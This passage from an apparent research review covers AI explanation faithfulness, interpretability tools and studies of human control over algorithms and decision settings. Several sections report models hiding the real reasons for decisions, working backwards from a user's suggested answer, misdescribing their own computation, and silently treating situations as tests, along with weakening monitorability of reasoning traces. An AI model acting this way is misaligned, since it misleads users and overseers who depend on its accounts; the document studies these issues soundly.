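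The models rarely followed a coded hint without mentioning it, even when they could have decoded it without writing out the steps. Need alone therefore does not explain why they wrote them out. The researchers suspect that training has made the models reason openly by default. However, nobody had told the models to hide anything, and the result may not hold for a model with an incentive to do so.

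These findings are compatible with the earlier ones because the two kinds of hint work differently. A model has to solve a coded hint, which leaves steps in its trace, whereas a professor's opinion can shift its answer without any calculation. A trace is therefore likely to be better evidence of how a model computed someone's tax than of why it rated one job applicant above another.

Newer models may also need to write out less of their reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that the reasoning traces of GPT-6 Astra are less useful for detecting problems than those of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If this trend continues, models will need to write out their reasoning for fewer tasks.

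### Explanations as predictions

An explanation can also be judged by whether it helps someone predict what the model would do in a slightly different case. This is more practical than checking whether the explanation matches every internal step. For example, if the explanation given for a model's rejection of a flat is the rent, a lower rent should change the model's answer.

*Would this change your answer?* uses experiments of this kind to test explanations of ordinary behaviour. In one case, a model chose the cartoon *Phineas and Ferb*, and its trace attributed the choice to the show having been a big hit. If that was the reason, the model should find other hits just as attractive and lose interest if the show were obscure. The researchers also found traces that contained no false reason but omitted an important part of the decision, so a reader could not have predicted what the model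 did.

By this standard, some of the self-explanations in the inserted-text experiment were useful. Qwen3-235B disclosed the plausible reason 70.9% of the time. A user who learned that the misuse of Einstein's name had kept him off the list could have correctly predicted that he would return if that concern were removed, because the model included the expected item in 99.8% of its lists without an inserted reason. The hostile reasons would have supported the same prediction, but the models seldom disclosed them.

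### Tracing the computation

Researchers can also look inside a model instead of asking it for an explanation. A language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers called activations. Its basic units, known as neurons, are hard to interpret because many seem to respond to several unrelated things.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues) dealt with this by training a second, more readable model to imitate parts of the first. The replacement model's units are called features, and many respond to a single recognisable idea, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "it". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used a replacement model with 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by Anthropic.

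To trace an answer, the researchers record which features are active and calculate how strongly each one influences the others and the next word. They discard the weak connections, group similar features by hand and draw what remains as a diagram. The diagram describes the replacement model, so they test it on the original model by suppressing or adding features and watching the output.

In one prompt, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the diagram, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". The diagram also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

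The method has also revealed a case in which Claude's explanation did not match its computation. When Claude added 36 and 59, one path produced an estimate near 92. Another determined that the sum must end in 5, because one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school: "I added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1", and so on.

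Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because a model learns to add and learns to explain addition in different ways. It learns to explain by imitating explanations that people have written, but it adds by whatever method worked in training, so its explanation need not match its method.

Tracing can also show a model working backwards from a planted hint. The researchers gave Claude a problem that required finding the cosine of 23,423, which it could not easily calculate, and then multiplying by 5. They told it that the user had got 4 as the answer. In the diagram, Claude divided 4 by 5 to get 0.8, which it then presented as the cosine. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, Claude's reasoning changed to fit. On an easier problem involving the square root of 64, Claude reached the right answer whatever the user suggested.

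### Too much to read

These examples are successes, and Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their diagrams gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, the diagrams captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. In the cosine case, the researchers also had a good idea of what to look for, and someone auditing an unfamiliar answer would not have that advantage.

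According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), it took a few hours of human effort to understand the paths behind a prompt of only tens of words. Each diagram explains a single token of output. The traces of the small R1 model from the previous section average more than 15,000 tokens, so at two hours per token, one trace would take more than 30,000 hours, or about 15 working years. AI systems could do much of that work, but a person would still have to read the result.

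In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons have understandable functions and that researchers had misread the early evidence. For instance, a neuron in an old image model seemed to respond to both cats and cars, but a second look showed that it was responding to a V shape found in both. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an AI start-up, and helped pioneer the study of individual neurons at OpenAI.

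In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons have one main function when each neuron's positive and negative activity are counted separately. About 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable.

Other researchers were less impressed, according to an *MIT Technology Review* article summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026). Chris Potts of Stanford University called the argument little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture much.

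The 90% and the 0.01% are estimates of different things. Someone could know the job of every employee in a large company and still not know why the company made a particular decision. Cammarata accepts that it is unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. If Cammarata is right, researchers may no longer need a replacement model, which would remove one source of error, but an explanation of a single answer could still be far too long to read.

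Two of the leading research teams have moved away from trying to explain models completely. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it was turning from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to more practical problems. A year later, Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's team had shifted towards research likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Complete explanation has proved difficult, but translating a model's activity into ordinary text is turning out to be feasible.

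### Translating activity into text

Anthropic points out that features and diagrams still need trained researchers to interpret them. Its newer method is meant to produce explanations that anyone can read. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) starts with two copies of the model being studied. The first copy learns to turn a list of activations into a written description. The second receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activations. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close, because a description that lets the second copy recover the activations must contain much of the information in them.

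The team used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The descriptions indicated that Claude sometimes treated a situation as a test without mentioning this in its output, and other methods supported that reading. In a separate benchmark, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately made to misbehave, and they did better with these descriptions than with the alternatives.

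However, the training does not directly reward a description for being true. A false statement would score just as well if it helped the second copy reconstruct the numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on, but someone reading a single description cannot tell which details to believe.

Anthropic already builds monitors on tools of this kind, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Tools for looking inside a model also do not always improve on what is visible from outside. *Would this change your answer?* tested whether such tools helped to explain the behaviour of Qwen3-8B and found no improvement.

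### What a short account leaves out

Even a true explanation can omit something that matters to the reader. Suppose two lenders use different models. The first model rejects anyone whose debts exceed 40% of their income. The second does the same, but also rejects applicants from certain postcodes. If an applicant from one of those postcodes has debts of 50%, both models reject the loan with the explanation that the applicant's debts are too high for their income, even though the second would have rejected them for their postcode alone.

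The explanation names a sufficient reason for both refusals, so the applicant cannot tell the two models apart. If the applicant pays off some of the debt and applies again, the first lender will approve the loan and the second will refuse it. A full list of the rules would have avoided the surprise. Such a list is easy to provide when there are two rules, but a language model has far too many influences on its output to list.

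Where the replacement model fails to match the original, Lindsey and colleagues add the difference to their diagrams as an error term. This shows how much is unexplained, but not what it is. The diagrams also take as given how the model directs its attention to different parts of the prompt. In the cosine example, they show Claude working backwards from the user's answer, but not why it attended to that answer.

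Explanations in products seldom include such a measure of what is missing. Readers are also poor at noticing omissions, as Park and colleagues found when they removed a necessary step from an AI's moral reasoning.

A short account can look convincing even when there is nothing to explain. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found apparent task-related brain activity, because it made so many comparisons that some were bound to look significant by chance.

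Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, describe similar failures in AI research. Several popular methods, including feature attribution and probes, can produce plausible explanations of untrained neural networks, whose connections are random and which have learned nothing. Méloux and colleagues therefore want researchers to test every explanation against specific alternatives and report how uncertain it is. One simple check is to run the same method on an untrained network. If the result looks just as good, the original explanation deserves little confidence.

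### People misreport their reasons too

People often give inaccurate accounts of their own thinking, so it may seem unfair to expect more of a model. Anthropic notes that even neuroscientists do not know all the details of how their own brains work, and patients accept a diagnosis without asking the doctor to describe the activity of his or her neurons. This is a good argument against demanding a complete account from a model.

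The comparison with doctors gives much less reason to believe a model's account of its own reasoning. Patients rely on a doctor's training and record, and on the chance of redress if something goes wrong, as well as on what the doctor says about their own reasoning.

People also know from long experience how other people make mistakes. A child who adds 36 and 59 and forgets to carry will get 85. A system that combines a rough estimate with an exact last digit could also get 85, but it could get 105 too, which forgetting to carry would not produce. A teacher who relied only on Claude's description of its method would look for the wrong errors.

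Models are also much easier to test than people. A researcher can put the same question to a model 500 times, with and without a professor's opinion in the prompt, and earlier attempts won't affect later ones. This experiment is impossible with one human expert, who would remember the earlier attempts. When a model's reasons matter, developers and researchers can often test them instead of trusting its explanation.

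### Using an explanation that may be unfaithful

Claude described its method of addition incorrectly, but a reader could follow the steps it gave and confirm that the answer was 95. Similarly, a proof is valid or invalid whatever process produced it. An unfaithful explanation can therefore still support an answer if readers can check each step and checking takes less effort than solving the problem from scratch. This may partly explain why ChatGPT-5's justifications helped students with logic questions, which contained all the information they needed.

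The same explanation is a poor guide to what the model will do next. Someone who believed that Claude carried the 1 could predict its answers to most simple sums, but not the kinds of mistakes it would make on difficult ones. Checking an answer also doesn't show whether the model would have given the same one to a different user.

That matters most in decisions about people. The loan applicant can check their debts and income to confirm that the stated reason is true, but that won't reveal the rule about postcodes. The lender, however, can resubmit the application with lower debts and two different postcodes, and see whether the decision changes.

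## Does letting people change an AI's answer lead to better reliance?

People are more willing to use an AI system if they can change its answers. When the AI is more accurate than they are, this improves their decisions because more of them use it. But their changes often make the AI's answers worse, and in one experiment people were slightly less likely to correct its largest errors than its smaller ones. Being able to change an AI's answers seems to affect how much people rely on it more than how well they judge its advice.

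Most of the experiments involve forecasting with a statistical model. The forecasts are numbers, so researchers can measure how far a forecast is from the truth and how far people move from the model's forecast.

### Why people reject a better forecaster

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found in *Algorithm Aversion* that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. Most participants who had not seen the algorithm perform chose it over a human. Those who had seen its forecasts were much more likely to choose the human, even when they had watched the algorithm do better. No algorithm can predict exam results or sales perfectly, so this reaction could put people off almost any forecasting algorithm they see in use.

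One explanation is that people expect an algorithm to keep making mistakes but think a person could learn from them or notice an exception. People would then find it hard to accept a forecast they could not change when it looked wrong. Letting them change it might remove that objection.

### How much control do people need?

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested this idea by asking people to predict American high-school students' percentiles on a maths test (the percentage of students who scored lower). Participants saw nine facts about each student, such as favourite subject and family socio-economic status. A statistical model used the same facts, and the researchers told participants that it was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

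In the first two studies, most participants chose between the model's forecasts and their own before making 20 predictions. They earned more for smaller errors. The groups differed in how much they could change the model's forecasts if they chose to use them.

| Study | Changes allowed | Chose the model | Average change by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (288 people in a laboratory) | None | 32% | – |
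| 1 | Any amount, on 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% | 5.3 percentiles |
| 1 | Up to 10 percentiles on every forecast | 76% | 4.7 percentiles |
| 2 (816 people online) | None | 47% | – |
| 2 | Up to 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 percentiles |
| 2 | Up to 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 percentiles |
| 2 | Up to 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 percentiles |

In both studies, people who could change the forecasts made significantly smaller errors than people who could not, because more of them used the model.

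Limiting changes to 2 percentiles worked about as well as limiting them to 10, although it gave people almost no power to correct the model. Even if every change had been in the right direction, the average error could not have fallen below 15.5 percentiles. People therefore seem to have valued having some influence over the answer more than being able to fix mistakes, so a control with no effect might also persuade them to accept the model.

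The preference for forecasts that can be changed extends to those made by people. In a further experiment with 2,014 people, the option to change forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share choosing the algorithm from 46% to 69%, and the share choosing another, non-expert person's forecasts from 21% to 41%.

Study 3 tested whether people would stay with the model after using it. In the first round, 818 people made ten forecasts using a method the researchers assigned. Some had to accept the model's forecasts, some could change them by up to 10 percentiles, and some could change them freely. People who could make changes were more satisfied with their method, but those who had to accept the model's forecasts had the smallest average error. The difference in error was significant only in comparison with people who could change the forecasts freely.

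Everyone then learned how well they had done and chose a method for ten more forecasts. Among people who had been able to make changes, 30% chose to use the model without changing it, compared with 12% of those who had been forced to accept its forecasts. Having control may have improved people's opinion of the model. But people without control had made no forecasts of their own, so they had not learned how hard the task was.

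In the second round, the average errors were:

- 17.9 percentiles for people who chose to make limited changes
- 18.2 for people who chose the model alone
- 20.3 for people who chose to make free changes
- 24.5 for people who chose to use only their own forecasts

People picked these methods themselves, so better forecasters may have favoured some of them. However, the researchers randomly offered each person the option of either limited or free changes, and those offered limited changes made significantly smaller errors.

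### More use without better forecasts

In one study from an earlier draft of the paper by Dietvorst and colleagues, letting people change a model's forecasts made them more likely to use it but no more accurate. Participants ranked American states by their number of departing airline passengers, a task on which the model was off by 4.3 places on average. Of those who could not change the model's forecasts, 47% chose to use it, compared with 77% of those who could change 10 of its 20 forecasts by any amount. The two groups' errors were about the same size.

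One reason is that people made large changes when there was no limit on size. On the ten forecasts they were free to overrule, they moved an average of 4.2 places away from the model. Another group could change every forecast by up to 5 places, but moved only 1.8 places on average. That group chose the model almost as often (75%) as the first group and made smaller errors, though the difference in errors narrowly missed statistical significance.

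The draft also reports that people who could change the student forecasts lost less confidence after learning how far off they had been. That would be useful with a good model but could hide the faults of a poor one. The later version leaves out this comparison because people gave the second set of ratings after reading about two other methods, which might have affected their answers.

### Control compared with an explanation

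Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, tested control and explanation together. They asked 280 people to predict how many bicycles a rental scheme would rent out in a given hour, based on the time, type of day and weather. Hourly rentals ranged from 0 to 1,000 and averaged 190, and the model's predictions were off by about 80.

The model was interpretable because it calculated a separate contribution from each input, such as temperature or time of day, and added them together. About half the participants saw graphs of these contributions before they started. The researchers also varied whether people could change the model's predictions by up to 50 bicycles, by any amount, or not at all. People who could change them by any amount always saw the predictions, so they did not have to choose whether to use the model.

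| Changes allowed | Chose the model | Average error with graphs | Average error without graphs | Average error overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | 121.6 | 137.0 | 128.3 |
| Up to 50 bicycles | 73.9% | 105.8 | 113.4 | 109.5 |
| Any amount | – | 96.6 | 102.7 | 100.0 |

Giving people control raised their use of the model by 23 percentage points. Showing them the graphs made no significant difference (63.9% of people chose the model with graphs and 60.2% without). This fits the earlier finding by Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al. that people who saw a model's formula did not follow its estimates more closely.

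People who saw the graphs made slightly smaller errors at every level of control, but the overall difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Bohlen and colleagues estimate that an experiment would need 1,289 participants to detect an effect this small reliably. The graphs may also have been a weak test of explanation, because people saw them before they knew they would have to choose. They also described the model in general instead of explaining each prediction, which may have weakened the test further.

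Giving people control reduced errors, but every group's average error was still higher than the model's, which was about 80. Someone who accepted every prediction would therefore have done better than the average participant in any group.

Individual results were more mixed. Of the 280 participants, 68 did better than the model, and 67 of those could see its predictions. Bohlen and colleagues take this to suggest that seeing the predictions helped people find and correct the model's mistakes. Some of them may have just been lucky, since anyone who makes small changes has a fair chance of beating the model over 20 predictions.

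### Other remedies for algorithm aversion

Changing a forecast gives people control over the outcome, while having a say in how developers build the model gives them control over the process. In *The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration*, Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) compared the two kinds of control with participants from two online platforms. Letting people choose the training algorithm made them more willing to use the model, but letting them change its inputs did not. Giving people control over both process and outcome worked no better than giving them only one kind.

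Two kinds of control did not work better than one, as they should have if people wanted as much influence as possible. This fits the finding that a small amount of control is enough. But the effect of control is not entirely dependable. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a later paper on this research, Cheng reports that the replication only partly confirmed the benefit of control over outcomes.

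*Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) pooled 89 results from 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion. The average effect was small, at 0.23 on a standardised scale. Changes to the setting in which people used the algorithm had a larger effect of 0.55. The most promising changes included telling people how many others had found the algorithm useful and describing the task as more objective.

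The analysis measured how much these remedies reduced aversion, not whether people made better decisions. For instance, describing a task as objective gives people no information about the algorithm's quality, so it might also increase the use of a bad one.

### When is more use a gain?

Letting people change a model's answers has a benefit and a cost. The benefit is that some people use the model who would otherwise have relied on themselves. The cost is any error that people add when they change its answers. Suppose that

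- *h* is the average error of people working alone,
- *m* is the model's average error,
- *a* is the average error that people add by changing its answers, and
- the share of people using the model rises from *u*₀ to *u*₁ when they can make changes.

If the people who switch to the model are typical, the average error falls by

(*u*₁ − *u*₀)(*h* − *m*) − *u*₁*a*.

In the bicycle experiment, 51.1% of people who could not change the predictions used the model, with an error of about 80 bicycles. The group's average error was 128.3, so those who did not use the model must have been off by about 179. Among people who could change the predictions, use rose to 73.9%. If they had left the predictions alone, the average error would have fallen to about 106, but it fell to 109.5. Greater use can therefore account for the whole improvement, and the changes appear to have added about 5 bicycles of error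 among people who used the model.

The model was so much more accurate than people working alone that people's changes to its forecasts could have added about 30 bicycles of error before cancelling the benefit. The margin was much smaller for the student forecasts, where people who relied on themselves in the final round were off by 24.5 percentiles and the model was off by 18.2. If control raises use of the model from 47% to 70%, as it did in Study 2, changes can add only about 2 percentiles of error before the benefit disappears. People who changed its forecasts freely did about 2 percentiles worse than the model, while those who made limited changes did no worse. These figures combine two studies and ignore differences between the people who chose each method, but they suggest why limiting the size of changes can matter.

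Using advice more is most likely to help where people reject a lot of good advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the general public and US Military Academy cadets identified aircraft with the help of advice. Both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time, significantly more often than they accepted incorrect advice.

Most of the experiments on control cannot show whether it helps people tell good forecasts from bad ones, because people decided whether to use the model before seeing any of its forecasts. People who could tell good forecasts from bad would change a forecast more when it was further from the truth.

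### Do people correct the worst errors?

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested whether people do this, using the same student forecasts. Their 292 participants, mostly students in Switzerland, chose between recommendations from an algorithm and from another person. Participants knew that the two sources were equally accurate on average. For each forecast, the two recommendations were within 2 percentiles of each other. One group had to accept the recommendations, while the other could change them by any amount. During the experiment, nobody learned how accurate the forecasts were.

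People chose the algorithm 66% of the time when they had to accept its recommendations, so most did not show algorithm aversion. When they could change the recommendations, that share rose by 7 percentage points. Because the algorithm was no more accurate than the human source, any difference in accuracy had to come from the changes people made, not from choosing the algorithm more often. These changes made the forecasts slightly worse, raising the average error from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles (p = 0.04).

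People did not simply approve whatever they saw. They changed 63% of the recommendations. But they were no better at finding the ones that most needed changing:

| Recommendation | How often people changed it | Average size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Among the worst quarter (off by at least 26 percentiles) | 60% | 9.6 percentiles |
| All others | 64% | 11.3 percentiles |

Sele and Chugunova conclude that people failed to act as an "emergency brake". Both differences were statistically significant and held whether the recommendation came from the algorithm or a person.

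However, participants may have had no way to recognise the worst errors, because they saw the same facts about each student as the algorithm had used. If a student with a strong record did badly on the test, nothing on the screen would have revealed it. The experiment therefore shows only that permission to intervene does not help when people cannot tell a bad forecast from a good one, not that they would overlook an obvious mistake.

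People who could make changes were also more confident in their forecasts, even though they were less accurate. Their average confidence rating was 48 out of 100, compared with 41 for those who could not make changes. Participants were also asked how often a person should monitor algorithms that make important decisions, and their average answer was 75 on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always).

### When the user knows better

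If an AI is less accurate than its user, relying on it more makes the user's decisions worse. Suppose people working alone are off by 15 units on average and the model by 20, and letting people change the model's answers raises their use of it from 50% to 75% of cases. If they use the answers unchanged, the average error rises from 17.5 to 18.75 units. Giving people this control reduces the average error only if their changes cut the model's error by more than about 1.7 units.

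People can improve a model's answer if they have information that the model lacks. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the example of a model that predicts whether someone will go to the cinema. Anyone who knows that the person has just broken a leg should overrule the model, however accurate it usually is. A sales manager may likewise know about a promotion or a supply shortage that is missing from the data.

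In *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems*, Feddersen (2024) reviews evidence from companies whose managers adjust statistical forecasts. At a British healthcare company, managers were good at picking out inaccurate forecasts, and their large changes improved accuracy more often than their small ones. At a British pharmaceutical company, large downward changes helped, while upward changes, especially small ones, reduced accuracy on average.

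A tight limit on changes could therefore do harm in such companies, because it would block the large corrections that tend to help and allow the small ones that often do not. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that limits may not improve accuracy when forecasters have important information that the algorithm lacks. Feddersen also cites an experiment in which overly restrictive software led people to make larger and more harmful changes.

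Feddersen's own experiment had 230 participants who worked, or hoped to work, in sales or management. They reviewed two-week sales forecasts for food products at Walmart. One group saw only the forecasts. Another also saw how the model had built each forecast from the general level of sales, weekly and yearly patterns, and events such as holidays. A third group saw this breakdown and could change both the components and the final figures.

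| What people saw and could change | Forecasts changed | Average error relative to the model's | Satisfaction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts only | 86% | 7% higher | 5.13 |
| Forecasts and their components | 78% | 5% higher | 4.74 |
| Forecasts and components they could change | 62% | 8% higher | 4.31 |

The differences in error between the groups were not statistically significant. But people with the most control had the most variable results, because redrawing a weekly pattern could alter many days' forecasts at once. They were also less satisfied than people who saw only the forecasts, and reported a poorer understanding of the model than the other groups did.

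Participants had no extra information about the products and earned a bonus only for improving on the model, which encouraged them to make changes. Feddersen calls this close to a worst case for adjustments. Changes still improved the average forecast for some products, but only where the model was less accurate than a simple method that averages past sales and gives more weight to recent ones. The clearest improvement was for a product whose forecast was visibly too low on the sales graph.

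## What happens when people set how the AI decides?

Letting people adjust decision settings, such as how likely a disease must be before software flags a scan, can make them trust a system more. In one experiment, military medics usually preferred an AI that shared their priorities. There is much less evidence that people choose good settings. When researchers changed the penalties for errors, students moved an alarm threshold in the right direction, but only about a quarter as far as they should have.

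Unlike a correction to a single answer, a decision setting changes every later answer, including those nobody checks. People may later learn from the facts whether a correction was an improvement, but choosing a setting often means choosing between two kinds of error, and facts alone cannot settle that choice.

### When should an alarm sound?

Suppose that software estimates the probability *p* that a scan shows disease. A false alarm has a cost *F* and a missed disease has a cost *M*, while correct results cost nothing. An alarm is a mistake only if the patient is healthy, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*. The expected cost of staying silent is *p* × *M*. The software should therefore raise an alarm when *p* × *M* is at least (1 − *p*) × *F*, which is the same as

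*p* ≥ *F* / (*F* + *M*).

The threshold is 10% if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and 50% if the two errors are equally bad. Botzer, Meyer and colleagues give a more general version of this calculation in *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, in which correct results can also have a value.

In a made-up example, the same software reads 1,000 scans, 50 of which show disease, at two settings.

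| Setting | Diseased scans found | Diseased scans missed | False alarms | Correct answers | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 45 | 5 | 190 | 80.5% | 19% |
| Strict | 35 | 15 | 57 | 92.8% | 38% |

The sensitive setting finds 10 more cases of disease but raises 133 more false alarms. It is better only if missing a case is more than 13.3 times as bad as a false alarm. The percentage of correct answers does not show which setting is better, because software that never raised an alarm would be correct on 95% of the scans.

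The software distinguishes diseased scans from healthy ones about equally well at both settings (*d′* is about 2.1). Only how readily it calls a scan diseased changes, with *c* moving from −0.22 to +0.52. The software can be wrong about a particular scan, but scans cannot establish whether a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm or 10 times. The setting expresses a value judgment, so the AI cannot be right or wrong about it in the usual sense.

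A setting reflects the user's values only if people act on the alarms. If doctors at the sensitive setting got tired of false alarms and dismissed half of all alarms at random, they would find about 22 cases and still follow up 95 false alarms. The strict setting would then find more cases with fewer false alarms to follow up. This risk is realistic, since Botzer and colleagues cite research in which people responded to alarms more slowly and less often when fewer of them were genuine.

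### Do people choose the right threshold?

Botzer and colleagues asked 72 engineering students to run a simulated production line. A red or green signal was their only information about whether each product was faulty. They set the threshold for the signal to turn red and could change it after every ten products. In some batches they lost 120 points for a missed fault and 50 for a false alarm, and in others these penalties were reversed. Either 15% or 85% of the products were faulty.

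Under the rule above, the signal should turn red at a 29% probability of a fault when misses cost more, and at 71% when false alarms cost more. The students raised the threshold when false alarms cost more, but by less than 0.5 on the experiment's scale, compared with the best change of about 1.7.

Some students also saw, for each threshold, the probability that a product was faulty when the signal was red or green. They lost an average of 8.7 points per product, compared with 11.8 for students who saw no such figures. A third group saw how often the signal would catch a fault and how often it would raise a false alarm. They lost 9.9 points, which was not significantly different from either of the other groups.

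The probabilities helped students adjust to how common faults were, but not to how bad each kind of error was. Their choices best fitted a rule that maximises the number of correct answers and treats all errors as equally bad. This is a serious weakness, because the user is supposed to weigh one kind of error against another.

Botzer and colleagues also describe earlier experiments with mixed results. In one from 1998, people who adjusted their own thresholds did nearly as well as people whose system set the best threshold automatically, but about 30% of their adjustments went in the wrong direction. In another, from 2002, users of a forecasting system were more satisfied when they could change the display and the forecasting model. Their performance did not improve overall, because some chose poor models.

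The students had an easier task than most users, since they knew the costs and learned after each product whether they had been right. Meyer and Sheridan (2017), in *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds*, argue that users often cannot find the right threshold because they react strongly to false alarms and the information they need is hard to collect. At the sensitive setting in the example, a doctor would deal with 190 false alarms but might not learn about the 5 missed cases for months or years. This experience would push the doctor towards the strict setting, however serious they thought a miss was compared with a false alarm.

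### Steering an image search

Other settings control which features of a case count. *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making* (Cai, Reif and colleagues, 2019) presents some built for pathologists, who diagnose cancer from tissue samples. The software, SMILY, takes a tissue image and finds similar ones from past patients, along with their diagnoses. Images can be alike in ways that don't matter for a diagnosis, so pathologists could crop the image to one region, pick out useful results to get more like them, or move sliders for medical concepts such as "fused glands".

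The sliders work because the software turns each image into 128 numbers that act as coordinates, with similar images close together. Two pathologists labelled 100 images, and the team used these labels to calculate the direction in which fused glands become more common. Moving the slider shifts the search in that direction, and the software returns the images nearest to the new position.

Twelve pathologists then assessed six prostate images on which other pathologists had disagreed. Each used SMILY for three and an ordinary list of similar images for the other three. They found SMILY's results more useful (4.7 versus 3.7 out of 7) and rated the system as more capable (6.0 versus 4.7). Trust differed most in benevolence, or how far they felt the system was on their side (5.8 versus 2.6).

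Diagnostic accuracy did not differ significantly between the versions. Cai and colleagues report that trust increased without a loss of accuracy, but with only 36 assessments per version, the experiment could have missed a sizeable loss or gain. They acknowledge that finding subtle differences would take a full clinical trial.

Pathologists could use the sliders to test a suspicion or to confirm it. The extent of gland fusion helps distinguish two grades of prostate cancer, and some participants moved the gland fusion slider both ways to see where a borderline case lay. But someone who already suspected the higher grade could turn the slider up, get mostly higher-grade images, and take them as support.

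### Cars that drive like their owners

An automated car also needs rules for matters of taste, such as how much space to leave or when to overtake. People may trust a car more if it drives as they do. *Designing The Drive* (2025) describes a way to test this in a simulator, where each person drives manually, rides in a standard automated car and rides in a personalised one.

Other evidence is indirect. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) compared people with low and high trust and found that they differed by less than a tenth of a standard deviation on questions such as how cautiously they drove and how impatient they got in rush hour. In *I don't like things where I do not have control* (2025), people's driving errors and risk-taking did not affect their attitudes to automated cars.

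These results show that people's own driving style is a poor predictor of their trust in automated cars in general, but not whether matching a car's style to its user's increases trust. A cautious driver and a fast one could each trust a car that drove like them and distrust one that did not. People may also want a car to drive more carefully than they do. There is therefore little evidence for matching a car's style to its user's.

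### Medics and an AI that shares their priorities

The US military's research agency, DARPA, has tested matching more directly. Its In the Moment programme builds AI systems for decisions on which experts disagree, starting with battlefield triage (deciding which casualties to treat first). In *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, Turek (2024) describes the goal as algorithms aligned with the decision-making attributes of trusted humans.

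*ALIGN* (2025) gives an example of a setting that changes a language model's decision. A thief and a person who tried to stop the theft are both injured, the thief more seriously. With no setting applied, the model treats the thief first because the thief's injuries are worse. With "moral desert" set to high, it treats the other person first, on the grounds that this person has more "moral merit".

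*Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes a system built by Kitware, a contractor. A language model scores each option against a set of attributes, and a separate statistical step turns the scores into a recommendation. The system can learn a person's priorities from a few examples of their decisions.

The programme's evaluation team reports results from 64 military medical staff, in McVay, de Visser and colleagues' *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*. The experiment had four steps:

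1. Participants made triage decisions that revealed their priorities, such as how far they favoured patients from their own unit or put their own safety first.
2. The team chose settings for the AI that matched each person's priorities closely or poorly.
3. Participants saw decisions made by a matched AI, a mismatched AI and a baseline AI.
4. They rated their trust in each decision-maker and chose which one they would delegate to.

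Participants trusted an AI more if its decisions were closer to their own, but the correlation was only about 0.22, so similarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust. The effect on delegation looks much larger, since participants chose the matched AI over the baseline in 85% of cases. The two results are compatible, because even a slight preference can decide a choice between two options. But participants had to choose one of the two AIs, so the 85% does not show how many would have delegated if they could have kept the decision themselves.

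Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran its own trials with the programme's methods in October 2025. According to Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* (2026), participants learned only afterwards that the "medic" whose decisions they had reviewed was an AI. Withholding this separates the effect of shared priorities from people's feelings about AI, but the trials therefore cannot show whether people would delegate to something they knew was an AI. Dstl's account gives no results.

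When a triage scenario has no right answer, nobody can say whether a medic was correct to delegate the decision to an AI. Real triage mixes value judgements with medical judgements that can be wrong, such as how fast a patient is bleeding. A medic who trusts an AI because it shares their priorities may also accept its medical errors, and an experiment on priorities alone would not detect this.

The distinction will matter more as the programme moves on. DARPA (2022) planned a second phase on mass-casualty events, but according to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, the phase that began in April 2025 covers cybersecurity and aims to let people delegate without supervising each decision. Kitware says DARPA wants to raise the share of decisions that people delegate from 60% to 85%. That target measures reliance, and reaching it would be an improvement only if the AI could be trusted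 with the extra decisions.

### Shared values without permission to act

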